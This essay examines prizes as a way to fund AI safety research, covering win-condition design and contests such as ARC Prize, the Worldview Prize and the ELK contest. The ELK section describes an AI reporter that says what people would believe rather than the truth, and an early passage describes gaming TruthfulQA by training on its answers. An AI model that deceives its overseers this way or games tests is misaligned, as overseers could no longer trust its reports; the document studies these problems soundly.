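Delaney warns that people will exploit a badly written win condition, and a larger purse gives them more reason to try. TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models give true answers, shows how this could happen. Many of its questions were chosen because the model GPT-3 had answered them wrongly, so a different model could score higher by making different mistakes, without being more truthful in general. A team could also train its model on the published answers.

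Organisers can make such tricks harder by keeping the test data secret. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, for example, gives entrants pairs of models and ranks the entrants by how often they identify the robust model in pairs they have not seen. But entrants are still rewarded for whatever the organisers chose to measure, whether or not it matters for safety.

A panel of experts can reject an entry that meets a prize's written criteria but not their purpose. However, reviewing entries takes up the judges' time, and entrants may study the judges' tastes instead of the problem. Rethink Priorities reported advice from Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, that entrants need to know what a winning proposal requires. If the only condition is that five alignment researchers must like the proposal, outsiders have little reason to spend months on it.

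IFP's grand challenge relies on rival teams to find weaknesses in each design. IFP admits that even good teams could not attack a system as well as a powerful country's intelligence services could. It also wants experts to examine the designs on paper first, because attacks in a contest probably won't reveal weaknesses such as a way to defeat the system by blackmailing an employee.

### Drawing researchers away from better work

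A large prize is meant to draw people away from their existing work, as Karnofsky pointed out, and it competes with other causes for attention. He thought it would be unfortunate to launch one and soon realise that a different prize would have been better. The funder could not easily withdraw the offer once teams had begun work.

Rethink Priorities suggested three checks before launching a prize. Almost all alignment researchers should accept the question, the intended entrants should respond well to it, and a strong sceptic of alignment prizes should look for faults the organisers can correct. Few questions would pass, since the author found no consensus on which ones matter most. An easier precaution is to run contests in cycles of about six months, so the funder can change the question as priorities change.

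Funders who award prizes retroactively don't have to fix a question in advance. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 in awards for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it. Harms had given $27,000 in an earlier round and hopes to make the prizes regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to aim at them. If that happens, though, researchers will start to anticipate what the judge wants, and Harms says the current awards reflect one person's perspective.

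### Secrecy and duplicated work

When only the winner gets paid, a team that publishes a useful partial result helps its rivals. Delaney expects teams to keep their partial results, tools and failed attempts to themselves, which means others waste time repeating the same work. The proposed remedy is smaller prizes along the way for partial results or instructive failures, on condition that teams share them.

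Intermediate prizes for partial results have to grow with the main prize. Suppose publishing a partial result would reduce a team's chance of winning from 10% to 8%. With a $100 million main prize, the team would lose $2 million in expected winnings, so the intermediate prize must be at least that large to make publishing worthwhile. With a $1 billion main prize, it must be at least $20 million. Organisers must also define and judge every intermediate prize, which takes some of the labour that a large prize was meant to save.

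### Who can afford to compete

Delaney worries that capable people will stay out because they cannot pay for research that may never earn anything, or because they dislike the risk. In verification, the cost of equipment alone is a serious obstacle. According to IFP, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a system that fills a rack more than $3 million.

One remedy is to combine push and pull funding, as IFP's grand challenge does by providing research budgets and clusters. But the organisers then have to choose which teams to support, a judgement that prizes are supposed to make unnecessary. IFP's simpler contests stay open to everyone because they provide nothing in advance.

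*Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes leaving the choice of teams to investors, who have good reason to choose carefully because their own money is at risk. But investors would need a clear win condition, because a team could do excellent work and still lose if the judges changed their minds. The proposal is therefore most plausible for hardware prizes and least plausible for prizes where a panel decides whether someone has solved alignment.

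### Making AI more capable by accident

Outsiders who work on a hard problem about advanced AI may discover ways to make AI more powerful. Rethink Priorities listed this among the main risks of an alignment prize and had no remedy to suggest. Publicity might also spread the belief that very powerful AI is close, which could encourage more people to build it. Organisers could describe the task without mentioning alignment, but this might excite people about advanced AI without teaching them about its dangers.

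The risk depends on the task. Karnofsky suspected that much of the research that fits easily into existing engineering traditions mainly makes AI products more impressive to users. A prize for models that follow instructions more reliably could have this effect. A prize for a meter that records a data centre's power use seems much safer, since the meter doesn't improve a model.

### Paying later

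Delaney's case for leaving prize money invested until someone wins it is strongest for donors with fast-growing assets, such as people at AI companies. If the donor's assets grow at a rate r, a prize of V payable in T years costs V/(1 + r)^T in today's money. An entrant who discounts future money at a rate d values the same prize at V/(1 + d)^T. For each dollar that the donor sets aside today, the prize is therefore worth

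((1 + r)/(1 + d))^T

dollars to whoever eventually wins it. Suppose a donor earns 25% a year and promises $100 million in five years. The donor needs to set aside about $33 million now. An entrant with a discount rate of 8% values the prize at about $68 million, so each of the donor's dollars does the work of two.

An entrant who also discounts at 25% values the prize at only $33 million, and the advantage disappears, as a reader of Delaney's essay objected. People who must give up a salary or borrow to compete may discount even more steeply. Investors who back risky ventures usually demand high returns, so relying on them to finance the teams would use up much of the gain from paying later.

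Entrants also have to believe that the money will still be there. Delaney recommends a reputable fund with a very low risk of bankruptcy. The FTX Future Fund, which had listed alignment prizes among its project ideas, closed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. A prize fund invested in AI companies could also lose much of its value if their shares fell. A donor who moved the money into safer assets would reassure entrants but give up the fast growth.

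Delaney sees another use for prizes among the same donors. Some researchers worry that taking money from people at AI companies, especially the companies' leaders, would hurt their reputations. A published win condition and independent judges would reduce that concern but not remove it.

### Which problems can carry a precise win condition

Verification has some of the clearest targets for prizes. One is to work out from a data centre's power use, temperature and similar readings whether its chips are training a model or running one. Training tends to use more power and to produce large, coordinated peaks. IFP notes early evidence that telling the two apart may be trivial when the operator isn't hiding anything, so it wants prizes to reward methods that still work when someone tampers with them or disguises the computation.

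Cryptography provides a target that is easier to measure. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a given answer without revealing anything else about the model, but it requires far too much extra computing to be practical. A prize could require entrants to keep the extra computing below a set limit. The ZPrize competitions, which companies funded to speed up this kind of cryptography, paid out more than $4 million. IFP reports average performance gains of 2.3 to 11.3 times, and up to 150 times in one category.

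Other agreements would be much harder to check. IFP's example is a rule that lets developers use reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) only to make the model more aligned. IFP thinks this may be impossible to verify even in principle. Whoever enforced the rule would need a way to recognise alignment, so better hardware alone would not be enough.

Organisers can set precise tasks in interpretability if they narrow the question, as they did in the Jane Street contest. Martian, an AI company, offered $1 million for interpretability research and focused on models that write code, because people can test code and trace what it does. The Alignment Research Center launched a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000 for better ways to estimate the behaviour of simple neural networks with random weights.

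Narrowing a task makes it easier to score, but the organisers then need a separate argument that solving it would make AI safer. In ARC's contest, someone still has to show that methods for random networks help with trained ones. A task can also sound more precise than it is. The FTX Future Fund suggested a prize for reverse-engineering 100% of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition model. Before anyone could claim the prize, the organisers would have to decide what counts as a complete explanation.

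It is hard to set a precise win condition for alignment as a whole because researchers disagree about what would count as a solution. In *if there was a millennium equivalent prize for ai alignment*, an online discussion from 2022, a writer asked for concrete and achievable milestones. One reply proposed giving the million dollars to whoever could clearly define the alignment problem, and another agreed that a definition would get researchers most of the way to a solution.

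In policy, even a measurable target can be the wrong one. *Pulling on AI safety with money* gives the example of paying $80 million for a one-hour meeting between an AI safety expert and the president. Anyone could check whether the meeting took place, but it might change nothing. Paying that much for access to a president would also raise serious ethical and legal questions.

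## What large prizes have produced

In September 2022, two months before it closed, the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its staff's minds about AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) explained that a few difficult judgements about AI guided how they would spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and that outsiders had not examined those judgements closely enough. $1.5 million was a cheap way to find out whether the judgements were wrong. The fund also wanted a decisive test of prizes as a way to give away money.

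### The AI Worldview Prize

The fund published its probabilities for three statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. It promised $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved a probability to a stated threshold, and $1.5 million for some larger changes. The starting probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own estimates.

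| Statement | Starting probability | $500,000 for reaching | Change in odds | $1.5 million for passing | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AGI ruins humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | 2.3 or 3.1 times | 3% or 75% | 5.7 or 17 times |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 2.3 or 3.3 times | 3% or 75% | 8 or 12 times |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | 3.5 times | not offered | |

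The changes in odds indicate how strong an argument had to be. A statement with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and evidence that is k times as likely if the statement is false as if it is true divides those odds by k. Moving Beckstead from 15% to 7% therefore took evidence about 2.3 times as likely if the danger was not real as if it was. Even this modest factor was hard to reach because he already knew the main arguments, so a winner had to find something new. He wrote that several reviews of the report he relied on most had helped him, but that none would have won a large prize.

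The fund also offered $200,000 for an analysis good enough to become the standard reference on one of these questions, and another $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one. It guaranteed at least $50,000 each to the three most useful entries and $15,000 each to at least three more. These guarantees totaled at least $195,000, although the fund could give fewer of these awards if someone won a larger one.

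Outsiders could not check whether an entry had really changed the judges' probabilities, and the judges had already spent tens of millions of dollars based on the views that entrants were challenging. The fund tried to reassure entrants by asking the forecasting company Good Judgment to choose a separate panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of its largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000, but could still miss out on most of a $1.5 million prize. The fund also reserved the right not to read every entry or explain its decisions.

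FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, six weeks before the contest was due to end. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead told entrants that they would very probably never be paid. He suggested that they save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy planned for 2023. The contest collapsed too early to show whether large prizes attract better arguments.

When FTX failed, people whose grants stopped could stop working, but prize entrants had already done weeks of unpaid work. A funder can protect entrants by giving the prize money to an independent body before the contest opens, with written rules for paying it out and for returning whatever nobody wins. The donors behind the pneumococcal vaccine commitment went further by having the World Bank take on their pledges as its own obligation, so manufacturers could expect payment even if a donor defaulted.

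### ARC Prize

The nonprofit ARC Prize has run a large contest every year since 2024 and published the results, which makes it one of the best sources of evidence on how AI researchers respond to a large prize. Its goals include speeding up the discovery of AGI, so a safety funder would not want to copy its target.

Entrants submit AI systems that solve visual puzzles. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts and scores only if one matches the answer exactly. People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two members of the public with no training solved each puzzle in the newer set, ARC-AGI-2.

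| Contest | Purse | Puzzles | Teams | Best prizewinning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | about 20% |
| 2024 | over $1 million | ARC-AGI-1 | about 1,400 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | about $1 million | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24% |

ARC Prize put most of its prize money in 2024 and 2025 into a grand prize for solving 85% of a hidden set of puzzles. The grand prize was $600,000 in 2024 and $700,000 in 2025, and nobody won it. In both years, ARC Prize paid $25,000 for the best eligible score and $50,000 for the best paper. One team scored 55.5% in 2024 but could not win because it kept its code private. In 2025 the organisers paid $137,500 for scores and papers, less than a seventh of the prize money on offer.

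The purse in 2025 was 50 times the one in 2020, but only 1.6 times as many teams entered. The standard contest model predicts about seven times as many. Entrants may have ignored a grand prize they thought they could not win, but the money paid out in 2025 was still almost seven times the 2020 purse, and for that increase the model predicts 2.6 times as many teams. The comparison is rough because the puzzles had become harder and the field had grown, but it does not suggest that entry is very sensitive to the size of the purse.

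The number of papers rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, although the top three paper prizes stayed the same. The winning paper in 2025 described a tiny AI system with 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, that solved 45% of the older puzzles and 8% of the newer ones. The third-place paper described a system with 76,000 parameters and no earlier training that solved 20% of the older puzzles. Both systems scored below the contest leader on the newer puzzles, but they gave researchers new methods to build on. A contest that paid only for the highest score would have given their creators little reason to enter.

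### Why commercial systems can't claim the prize

By the end of 2025, commercial systems scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the contest winner. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By March 2026, The Decoder described both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated. The grand prize for scoring 85% nevertheless remained unclaimed.

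ARC Prize is for open systems that are cheap to run. Entrants must publish their own code and methods for anyone to reuse, and any other software they include must have an open-source licence. The contest also cuts off internet access during scoring, so entrants cannot send the puzzles to a model on a company's servers. These rules exclude Claude, Gemini and GPT unless their owners release them as open source.

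The limit on computing power would exclude some of these systems even without the other rules. In 2025 ARC Prize gave each entry about $50 of computing time. The winning team, two NVIDIA researchers who adapted a small language model, spent 20 cents per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle and Poetiq's system about $31, or $264 and about $3,700 for the 120 puzzles in the private test.

The scores also come from different tests. ARC Prize keeps one set of puzzles completely private for the contest and uses another for commercial models, because testing those models requires sending the puzzles to outside companies. Training may distort the comparison further. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour codes although the prompt had not mentioned the puzzles or their colours. Chollet and his colleagues took this as a sign that the model's training data included a lot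 of ARC data.

The gap grew with ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that an AI agent must explore without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, using the organisation's standard software for connecting models to the games. With software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%. The contest offers $700,000 for a score of 100%, but Astra was ineligible because it needs a connection to OpenAI's servers and OpenAI has not published the model.

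A funder that wants methods independent researchers can inspect and afford to run needs rules like ARC Prize's, though the best systems in the world may then never enter. Safety funders often want such methods, since a monitoring tool that only one company can examine is of limited use to anyone else. A funder that only wants proof that AI can solve the puzzles doesn't need these rules, because the companies have already supplied that proof at their own expense.

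ARC Prize has made its main award for 2026 a relative prize. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, which set out the terms before the launch, lists $425,000 for the top eligible entry whatever its score, and a further $200,000 for the first to reach 85%. The main award is 17 times the previous year's first prize. The organisers expect to announce the results on 4 December 2026.

The 2025 winner's published code has helped at least one later team. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined that code with a new program and scored 31.53% on the contest's public leaderboard. Their own program, which contains no neural network, scored 13.33% on a set of published puzzles.

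### The Konwinski Prize

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, promised $1 million for the first open-source AI system to fix more than 90% of a set of real software problems. Many models have seen the questions in popular coding tests during training. Konwinski explained in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that the organisers prevented this by using only problems reported after the deadline for entries.

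The first round attracted 616 teams. The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000. Konwinski kept the million-dollar offer open.

The 2025 ARC contest had a purse of about the same size but attracted more than twice as many teams. It had a longer history and more publicity, and its puzzles may also have been more appealing than a list of software faults. Both contests set a target far above what entrants could reach, but they also offered smaller prizes. Without these, hundreds of teams would have worked for a year and none would have won any money.

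### Cars, films and carbon

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose self-driving vehicle finished a 142-mile desert course fastest, within a ten-hour limit. Fifteen vehicles started, but the best of them travelled only a little over seven miles, so DARPA paid nothing. It promptly announced another race and doubled the prize. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford team won the $2 million with a time of just under seven hours.

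Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team in DARPA's contest, and Chris Urmson, from a rival team at Carnegie Mellon University, later helped create Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. The people who learned to build a vehicle that could cross a desert probably mattered more than the vehicle the money paid for. It is harder to judge how much the contest sped up the industry, since both men worked at leading robotics departments and might have built self-driving cars anyway.

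The Netflix Prize had a win condition that anyone could calculate. Netflix scored teams on the root-mean-square error of their predicted film ratings. Its own system had an error of 0.9525 stars on the hidden test data, and teams had to reduce that by 10%, to 0.8572. More than 40,000 teams registered between 2006 and 2009. The winners reached 0.8567. A rival team matched this to four decimal places but submitted 20 minutes later and received nothing.

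The winning system met the accuracy target Netflix had set, but the company never put the full system into service. It used only two methods from an earlier stage of the contest. The winning system combined more than a hundred models, and Netflix decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company was also moving from posting DVDs to streaming films, for which predicted star ratings were less useful.

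XPRIZE Carbon Removal had a much larger purse, $100 million from the Musk Foundation. Finalists had to remove 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and show how they could eventually remove a billion tonnes a year. About 1,300 teams from 88 countries took part. The organisers gave $5 million to student teams and $1 million each to 15 teams early in the competition. Mati Carbon won the $50 million grand prize in 2025. It spreads crushed rock on Indian farmland, where the rock reacts with carbon dioxide from the air.

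Supporters point out that the participating companies raised $3.3 billion during the contest, 33 times the purse. Some of those companies would have raised money without a contest. Governments introduced subsidies in the same years, and a group of companies led by Stripe promised to buy $925 million worth of carbon removal. The leading teams sold credits for 9.4 million tonnes but had removed only about 244,000 tonnes.

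### The food prize that nobody won

In December 2020 XPRIZE launched Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million contest to make substitutes for chicken breast or fish fillet. AgFunderNews' *‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize* reports that the top three teams would receive $7 million, $2 million and $1 million. Another $2 million was for cheap, animal-free liquid for growing cells, and the remaining $3 million was for other participants.

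XPRIZE received more than 350 entries, according to Hotel and Catering, and chose 28 semi-finalists in 2021. It then changed the rules to give the contest's main sponsor, an Abu Dhabi government body called ASPIRE, a right of first refusal over investments and licensing deals, with 90 days to decide on each. A young company that needs new investors can't easily keep them waiting for three months. At least five companies, including Eat Just and Wild Type, left in early 2023, and only six teams reached the finals in July 2024.

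None of the teams won. XPRIZE's *UPDATE ON FTNB* (2024) announced in October that they had come close and that XPRIZE had paid $3 million at the semi-final stage. It also says that the judges have "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner.

Four of the six finalists protested publicly. They argued that they had passed every pass/fail test and that the rules then promised the money to the three highest-scoring teams. One of the judges, the food scientist Kantha Shelke, replied that no team had met the minimum scoring requirements. A finalist answered that the published guidelines contained no minimum score. The teams and the organisers also disagreed about how close the imitation had to be. The judging criteria required products to "closely mimic" meat or fish, while XPRIZE's statement referred to replicating or outperforming them. XPRIZE had also used the word "replicate"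 in an early draft of the contest's design.

The finalists had a stake in the outcome, and some of the harshest criticism was anonymous, but nobody disputes that the rules changed midway or that the judges could withhold the prize. One contestant told AgFunderNews that teams had spent money on products designed for the contest instead of ones ready to sell, and would not have entered if they had known how it would end. XPRIZE maintains that the contest advanced the field.

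A panel judging whether someone had solved alignment would need similar discretion. Entrants would accept that discretion more readily if the organisers published any minimum score before entry, gave written reasons for their decision and guaranteed a substantial sum for the best entry. The Worldview Prize guaranteed a minimum payout but let the fund withhold its reasons.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

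In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to encourage the supply of vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers who met the agreed standards would receive an extra payment on their first doses. In return, they had to keep supplying poor countries at a low price for years.

By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had been vaccinated through the programme, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Dividing the $1.5 billion by that estimate gives about $2,100 per life, but this leaves out the ordinary price of each dose and assumes poor countries would not otherwise have received the vaccines. Those countries eventually paid $2 to $3 a dose, compared with $50 to $100 in rich countries.

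The commitment did less to speed up research. The first two vaccines to qualify, from Pfizer and GSK, were already far advanced when the donors made it, so it mainly paid companies to manufacture and sell more of something they knew how to make. Rethink Priorities lists the failure to accelerate research among the main criticisms, along with high costs and the lack of any incentive to transfer technology to developing countries.

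### Paid milestones and shared work

The Vesuvius Challenge used paid milestones to reduce the secrecy and duplicated work that a single large prize encourages. It began in March 2023 and aimed to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 had turned to charcoal. Researchers had scanned the unopened scrolls with X-rays but could not see the ink. The organisers offered $700,000 to anyone who could read four passages of at least 140 characters each by the end of the year.

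The organisers also paid smaller prizes for useful tools and discoveries, on condition that the winners published them. Casey Handmer noticed a faint texture like cracked mud in the scans and received $10,000 for showing that it marked ink. Luke Farritor, a student, used the texture to train a model that found the first word, which won him $40,000. He later joined Youssef Nader and Julian Schilliger, and the three won the $700,000. Schilliger had already won prizes for his software for tracing the scroll's surface. The organisers also hired people to trace the surface full-time and gave everyone the results, so paid workers as well as contestants contributed to the outcome.

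Sharing breakthroughs can prevent a lot of duplicated work. Suppose ten teams work on a problem with three steps, and the time a team needs for each step is random (exponentially distributed) with an average of 100 hours. If the teams publish each breakthrough immediately, the first team completes a step after an average of 100/10 = 10 hours, and everyone moves to the next. The whole problem then takes an average of 30 hours, or 300 hours of work across the ten teams. If they keep everything secret, one team has to complete all three steps itself. The fastest team takes about 97 hours on average, so the ten teams work about 970 hours in total.

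Real contests gain less, because teams publish at deadlines and some may wait for others to do the work. Netflix paid $50,000 a year for the best progress, but winners had to publish their methods. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $75,000 for milestones in June and September 2026 and pays only teams that publish their code.

ARC Prize (2026) reported that the company Tufa Labs took first place in June with a successor to a program that had won an earlier trial contest. The entries in second and third place both started from the organisers' template and used the same Google model in much the same way. Sharing saved their creators time but made the entries more alike. When luck matters, a contest benefits from many independent attempts, so an organiser may want to let teams explore separately for a few months before the first compulsory release.

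### How often anyone wins

AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, spent 10 to 12 hours compiling a list of inducement prizes for technical or intellectual goals.

The list's summary table covers 18 prizes, not counting a series of aviation prizes from the *Daily Mail*, which the list does not sort into winners and failures. Funders had awarded seven of the 18, and the other 11 were still open. None had expired, so counting only the prizes that had ended would give a misleading success rate of 100%.

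The table obscures or omits some failures. It counts DARPA's two desert races as one prize that Stanford won, although the 2004 race had no winner. It lists Raymond Orteig's $25,000 prize for flying between New York and Paris as a success because Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927, but the original five-year offer expired without any competitors. It also seems to omit the Google Lunar X Prize, which closed in 2018 without a winner after teams had reportedly invested over $420 million.

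Adding these three failures and Feed the Next Billion, which ended after AI Impacts compiled its list, gives seven wins out of 11. This corrects for only a few known omissions, and the true rate could be much lower. People remember prizes that led to a famous flight or a new industry, so a few hours of searching will turn those up first. Archives also preserve the forgotten offers, and Khan found that the institutions she studied never awarded most of their prizes.

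The most useful base rate would come from a complete list of one organisation's prizes, including cancelled ones, with each prize's purse, number of entrants and final payments.

Even successful prizes can take years to win. Henry Kremer's prize for human-powered flight went unclaimed for 18 years, and the Ansari XPRIZE for eight. AI Impacts dates the British government's longitude prize from 1714 to 1735, the year John Harrison completed his first sea clock. But the prize's board never gave him the full award, and Parliament paid him only in 1773, when he was 80.

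## Contests judged by experts: essays and research proposals

Many AI safety contests ask for essays or research proposals, which no automatic test can rank. Using expert judges lets organisers ask about problems that nobody yet knows how to measure, but the results depend on the time and taste of a few people.

### From the call for entries to the payment

A judged contest usually begins with a public call describing the problem, the prizes and the deadline. Entrants publish their work or send it in, sometimes after getting comments on a draft. The judges then agree on the winners and pay them. In the spring 2018 round of the AI Alignment Prize, for example, entrants had two and a half months to publish new ideas about alignment, at any length. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who funded the prize, made the final decision. The organisers promised payment about two weeks after the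 deadline and described the judging only as subjective.

Judging essays takes a lot of expert time. Suppose a contest receives 135 essays, as one did in 2023. If two judges spend an hour each on every essay, and five judges then spend two hours each on every essay in a shortlist of 20, the total is 470 hours, or almost 12 working weeks. At $100 an hour, that costs $47,000. The time may matter more than the money, because the people best qualified to judge alignment research are often the ones doing it.

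A larger purse makes this worse. In the standard contest model, ten times the money attracts about three times as many entrants, so the judges have about three times as much to read.

When organisers can't state a precise standard, entrants have to guess what the judges like. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize advised people to look at previous winners, which is sensible but encourages imitation. Feedback on drafts is better guidance but takes time. One organiser found that most of his emails repeated the same advice, so he published a summary. The organisers also warned that they might be unable to comment on drafts if too many arrived, so a popular contest may give each entrant less help.

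### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, starting in November 2017. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* that the first round had gone far better than they had dared to hope. They had planned to give away $5,000 but gave $15,000.

| Round | Open | Entries | Prizes | Planned minimum | Paid |
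|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November–December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The organisers paid $60,000 in total. One published summary gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000 and match the announcements.

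The decline was steeper than the table suggests, because the rounds differed in length. The organisers received about 20 entries a month in the first round, 15 in the second, 5 in the third and fewer than 2 in the fourth. These counts are not strictly comparable, because Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted 12 participants in the third round, some of whom may have sent several pieces, and allowed only one entry per person in the fourth. They also made the fourth round longer, in case people had needed more time, but participation kept falling.

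Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won the top prize in the first round for an essay classifying the ways that pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal can defeat the goal. Another winner, Tobias Baumann, suggested giving an AI system an extra goal that its designers don't care about, so that anyone trying to threaten the system would target that goal instead. The judges also paid John Maxwell $2,000 for the philosophical ideas in a proposal they did not like as a whole, an award that a strict win condition might have ruled out.

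Slepnev thought novelty had attracted many people to the first two rounds. He considered the prize small in money and prestige, and doubted that anyone would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was a stronger motive, but a contest with fewer entries has less prestige, so the next round attracts even fewer. He guessed that ten times the money might restore the number of entries but would mostly attract bad ones. The organisers could have offered more money, but their time was limited. Slepnev suggested stopping, partly because he did not enjoy running a project that wasn't growing, and the others agreed.

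Readers had other explanations. One suspected that about 30 people had tried the first round and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write. Another thought that amateurs disliked competing with salaried researchers, and proposed splitting the prize in two. One part would bring prestige to the field. The other would run continuously and pay for any entry above a certain quality, minus any funding the author had already received for the work.

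Another reader argued that the decline should have stopped by itself, since fewer entries give each entrant a better chance of winning. The average payment per entry did rise, from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last. But entrants could not know how many rivals they would have, and the organisers stopped too early to find out whether the better odds would attract people.

The standard contest model also suggests that money was not the main attraction. With $5,000 on offer, 40 people would enter only if entering cost each of them about $3. Writing an article about alignment takes far more than $3 worth of time, so most entrants must have expected to gain something else. Maxwell wrote that thoughtful comments could be almost more rewarding than money. One reader began working on alignment because the prize made it seem that established researchers wanted ideas from amateurs.

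### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the second round's top prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on possible sources of misalignment. A reader objected that the paper was 67 pages long and that Everitt and Hutter had clearly been working on it already. If the prize was supposed to produce new research, the award looked like a waste of money.

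Christiano defended the award. He wanted people doing good alignment work to have plenty of money, and he did not consider it a loss to pay them. He also pointed out that if judges paid only for work that would not otherwise exist, every winner would need a plausible story about how the prize had changed their plans, and the judges would have no good way to check it.

Participants' accounts of how the contest affected their work vary. Garrabrant had left his essay about a fifth finished for months, and said he would probably not have completed it without the contest. Finishing it also led him to start publishing regularly. Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for an essay explaining her research programme. She thought she would otherwise have written it much later or not at all, because she usually published only work that contained new theorems. Another participant considered writing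 more for the prize but did no extra work.

Prizes to Garrabrant, Kosoy and Alexander Turner account for $38,000 of the $60,000 in prize money, including one prize that Garrabrant shared with Abram Demski. The judges may have recognised talent consistently, or they may have preferred a particular kind of work. Either way, a newcomer looking at the list of winners had reason to expect strong competition.

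Turner was closest to the kind of newcomer such a contest might be meant to attract. He was a student doing research on molecule design when he wrote two essays about preventing AI systems from causing unwanted side effects. He estimated that he spent 5 to 10 hours a week on the first, on and off for a few months, and his account of the second adds up to about 13 hours. If "a few months" means three, the $2,500 prize paid him between $17 and $32 an hour.

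After hearing from Turner and others, Slepnev concluded that a prize for the best work was a poor way to bring in beginners. He thought they needed gradual rewards and would gain more from a flat payment for studying or from help finding a mentor. But other readers warned that the field's few experienced researchers already had little time for mentoring, so money alone might not lead to more mentoring.

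### Getting a model to report what it knows

Christiano's next organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tried to make the judges' standard more precise. In January 2022 it launched a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to truthfully report information it has learned when people can't check that information.

Karnofsky (2022) explains the problem in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system protects the diamond by operating traps and other machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose a series that leads to video in which the diamond looks safe. But some actions are too complicated for people to follow, so the diamond might disappear while a tampered camera still shows it in place.

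To forecast the fake video correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the camera is no longer reliable. ARC wanted to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Trainers can reward correct answers only in cases where they know the truth. In those cases, two very different reporters do equally well:

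- The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the world.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people are wrong about what happened, which is when an honest answer would be most useful. Entrants had to find a training method that would produce the direct translator.

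ARC presented the task as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which the method would produce the human simulator instead. One such world is enough to rule out the method. This standard is demanding but quick to apply, because a researcher can reject a proposal without building anything.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the counterexamples ARC already had. ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that survived all of them, even if ARC could defeat it with a new one. A promising idea that ARC had not considered, or one that took a new idea to defeat, could earn $50,000. Entrants could send an outline and, if the organisers had time, learn whether it was likely to qualify.

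Everyone who met the standard in this contest could win at least $5,000, whereas entrants to the AI Alignment Prize divided a fixed purse. Rivals could still make the task harder, because ARC sometimes published a new counterexample after receiving several similar proposals, and later entrants also had to address it.

### What the ELK contest bought

ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals by the February deadline. ARC awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but nobody won $50,000.

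The number and quality of the proposals surprised the organisers, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entrants explored approaches that ARC had also considered. ARC had underestimated how often people working separately would have the same idea.

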